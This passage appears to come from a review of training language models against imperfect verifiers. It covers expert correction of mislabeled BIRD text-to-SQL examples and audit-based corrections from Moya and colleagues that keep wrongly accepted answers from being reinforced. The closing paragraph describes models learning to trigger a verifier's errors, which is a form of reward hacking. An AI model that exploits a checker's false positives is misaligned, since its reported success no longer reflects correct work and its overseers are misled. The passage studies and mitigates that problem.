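Correcting the data worked best where the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals. Models trained on the originals with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected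 examples. Correcting the data required expert work on every example, and it does not fix errors in the checker.

### Correcting the update with audits

Gupta and Joshi searched for studies published up to September 2026 and report that nobody had tested the corrections by Cai and colleagues or El Mansouri and colleagues against an exploitable false positive. There is little reason to expect them to work, because they treat a right answer and an accepted wrong answer the same way.

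In the closest test, Moya and colleagues add a correction based on extra information from audits, in which a trusted source says whether some of the answers are actually correct. At the model's current policy, the correction makes wrongly accepted answers less likely and right answers more likely if it is stronger than the verifier's push towards the errors. Experiments with simple decision problems and a language model confirmed both effects, even when the researchers audited only some of the answers.

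This condition is similar to the "python" case, where one trusted step in ten was too weak to offset the other nine. The number of audits a model needs therefore depends on how strongly the verifier rewards the error, and that strength can change as the model learns to trigger the error.
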